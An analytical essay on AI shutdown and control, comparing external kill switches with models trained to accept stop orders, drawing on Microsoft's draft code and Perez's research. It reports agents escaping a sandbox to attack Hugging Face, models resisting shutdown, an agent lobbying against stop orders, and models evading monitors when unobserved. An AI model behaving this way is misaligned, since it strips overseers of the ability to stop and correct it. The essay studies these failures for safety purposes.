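A test at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to contain AI agents and trace their actions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and escaped to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

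In the incident, one external control failed against agents that had a reason to get past it, and another worked without their cooperation. Perez treats the incident as evidence that resistance to being stopped now occurs outside the laboratory. This goes a little too far, because the agents were evading the test's barriers and its automated scorer, and there is no report that they defied an order to shut down.

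An imperfect control can still be worth having. In the 2011 forum debate *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, one contributor argued that safeguards should be judged by how much they change the probability of disaster, not by whether they make an AI completely safe. Another noted that failsafes take few resources. A third guessed that they mostly create "a false sense of security".

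An external stop can lower or raise the overall risk, depending on how people respond to it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the stop would prevent half of those disasters, cutting the risk to 5%. If the stop makes developers feel safe enough to release a system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the risk with the stop is 15%, which is higher than the original system's risk without one.

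Perez prefers external controls partly because he doubts the alternative, an AI that seeks its own shutdown. He objects that Conitzer's safety valve relies on developers to stop building stronger AI once an AI shuts itself down, which Conitzer also lists as an assumption. This is a weak reason to prefer an ordinary switch, which also relies on people, since they have to use it and then heed the warning.

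### A button that nobody presses

People may fail to use a switch that works. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The hazard was obvious, and anyone was allowed to press the button.

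Supervising an AI agent is harder because the hazard is often invisible, the supervisor may lack the authority to act, and attention fades when a process rarely needs intervention. People also tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong. Perez cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people can't perform.

To see how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez had language models from two companies independently classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harms or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

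The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because incidents that someone stops before they do any harm may be missing from the database. Still, it shows that having a way to intervene is often not enough. The authority and the means to intervene also have to be in place before the incident, since an agent can delete data or move money faster than a committee can decide who is in charge.

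### Microsoft's rules for accepting a stop

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft requires the company's models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Neither the businesses that deploy the models nor their users can override this requirement.

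A model that follows this rule accepts shutdown when someone tries to stop it, but the rule gives it no reason to seek shutdown. An agent that was always trying to get itself shut down would fit badly with the rest of the draft, under which models are expected to do the work that people authorise.

Other rules in the draft cover what a model might do before anyone tries to stop it. It must not expand its own access, bypass restrictions, hide traces of its actions from human auditors, or keep working after its authorisation expires. These rules matter because an agent can obey every stop order and still try to prevent one from being given, as Holtman's simulated factory did by lobbying.

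Microsoft would also require its models to treat any rule violation as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. If finishing a task would break a rule, the model should fail the task, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains. In the terms of the 2011 debate, Microsoft wants the rule to be part of the model's target, so that the model gains nothing by breaking it.

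Whether training achieves this depends partly on what the graders notice. Suppose they give a model 10 points for finishing a task and 0 for stopping when told, and take away 10 points if they catch it dodging a stop to finish. If they catch a fraction $d$ of these cases, dodging earns on average

$$10(1-d) - 10d = 10 - 20d.$$

Dodging averages −2 when $d$ is 0.6, so training favours stopping. When $d$ is 0.4, dodging averages +2, and training rewards it even though the rule forbids it.

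There are no results to judge yet because Microsoft has not trained its current models on the draft. It plans to use a revised version starting in 2027.

A model that accepts shutdown should do so wherever it runs, whereas an external switch requires a working control for every server, account and tool. The model can also stop more carefully than a switch would stop it. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the leak that the halt was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. Similarly, an agent that loses its access halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a mess.

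Microsoft plans to test, in one scenario, whether a model halts a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The published examples are synthetic conversations that one of Microsoft's own models generated. They can show whether a model responds correctly to a stop order, but not what it would do with real access and a nearly finished task.

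A model can also accept shutdown too readily. Perez describes an agent that followed a stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges after the stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A rule to respect shutdown attempts therefore has to specify whose attempts count, and the model needs a reliable way to check who is making them.

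Perez thinks that neither instructions nor training can reliably enforce a stop. His best evidence, Palisade's experiment, concerns instructions. Most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that are supposed to take priority. Microsoft intends to train its models on the code, and the experiment didn't test that kind of training.

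### How the two fail

A model's trained acceptance of shutdown is harder to classify than a switch, because people choose the training but don't know exactly what the model learns from it. The model might acquire a goal of shutting down when told to, a general dislike of defying people, or only a habit of obeying orders that resemble the ones in its training. These would look the same until the model had a strong reason to keep running.

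| | External stop | Trained acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Controls that reach every copy and tool, that the agent can't get round, and that someone uses in time | Training that carries over to new situations, and a way to recognise who may give the order |
| How it fails | The agent escapes or disables it, it misses a copy, or nobody uses it | The model refuses, delays, prevents the order, or obeys an impostor |
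| When people notice | Usually when they use it and the system keeps running, but perhaps not if a copy runs elsewhere | At once if the model refuses openly, perhaps never if it keeps them from giving the order |

In both columns, the failures that people are likely to miss happen before anyone gives an order. Some develop gradually enough to catch. Perez reports that in realistic tests without deliberate pressure, agents more often drift into a violation through a series of small, sensible-looking steps than resist a shutdown. In one study he cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That result is encouraging for mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch an agent that plans around it.

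### Why use both

The two kinds of stop depend on different conditions, so each can work when the other fails. An external stop can halt a model whose training went wrong, and a model that accepts shutdown will still stop even if operators have overlooked one of its accounts. Microsoft appears to want both. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the code informs "how we train MAI Models, the technical controls, the operational and monitoring systems".

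How much it helps to combine a model trained to accept stop orders with an external control depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose the model refuses one stop order in 50 and the control fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both happen once in 5,000 orders. But a model that refuses to stop may also have a reason to tamper with the control. If it has disabled the control in half of the cases where it refuses, both fail once in 100 orders, fifty times as often.

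Training a model to accept shutdown can make an external shutdown switch more reliable by reducing the number of models that have a reason to attack it. A new lock or a second switch might make an attack harder, but it doesn't reduce that number.

Using both stops at once can also hide a failure. If operators cut a model's access at the same moment they ask it to stop, they will record 1,000 successes after 1,000 stops, even if the model would have ignored 20 of the requests. They may then move the model to a setting where they control less of the equipment, trusting it to accept shutdown even though they have never observed it doing so.

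Barriers can hide a failure more subtly if a capable model learns when people will catch its attempts to get round them. Perez, drawing on work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, warns that such a model might try only when it would succeed unnoticed. There would then be fewer recorded incidents, which developers could mistake for better behaviour.

If a model always stops when asked, its operators may never learn that its shutdown switch is broken. For example, revoking the model's password might leave one of its connections open.

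Operators can avoid much of this by testing the model and the external control separately. They can run the model in a secure sandbox, ask it to stop, and record what it does for several minutes before cutting its access. They can test the external control on a simple program written to ignore every request. In a real emergency, they shouldn't wait to see whether the model complies, because the delay would give a model that doesn't comply time to act.
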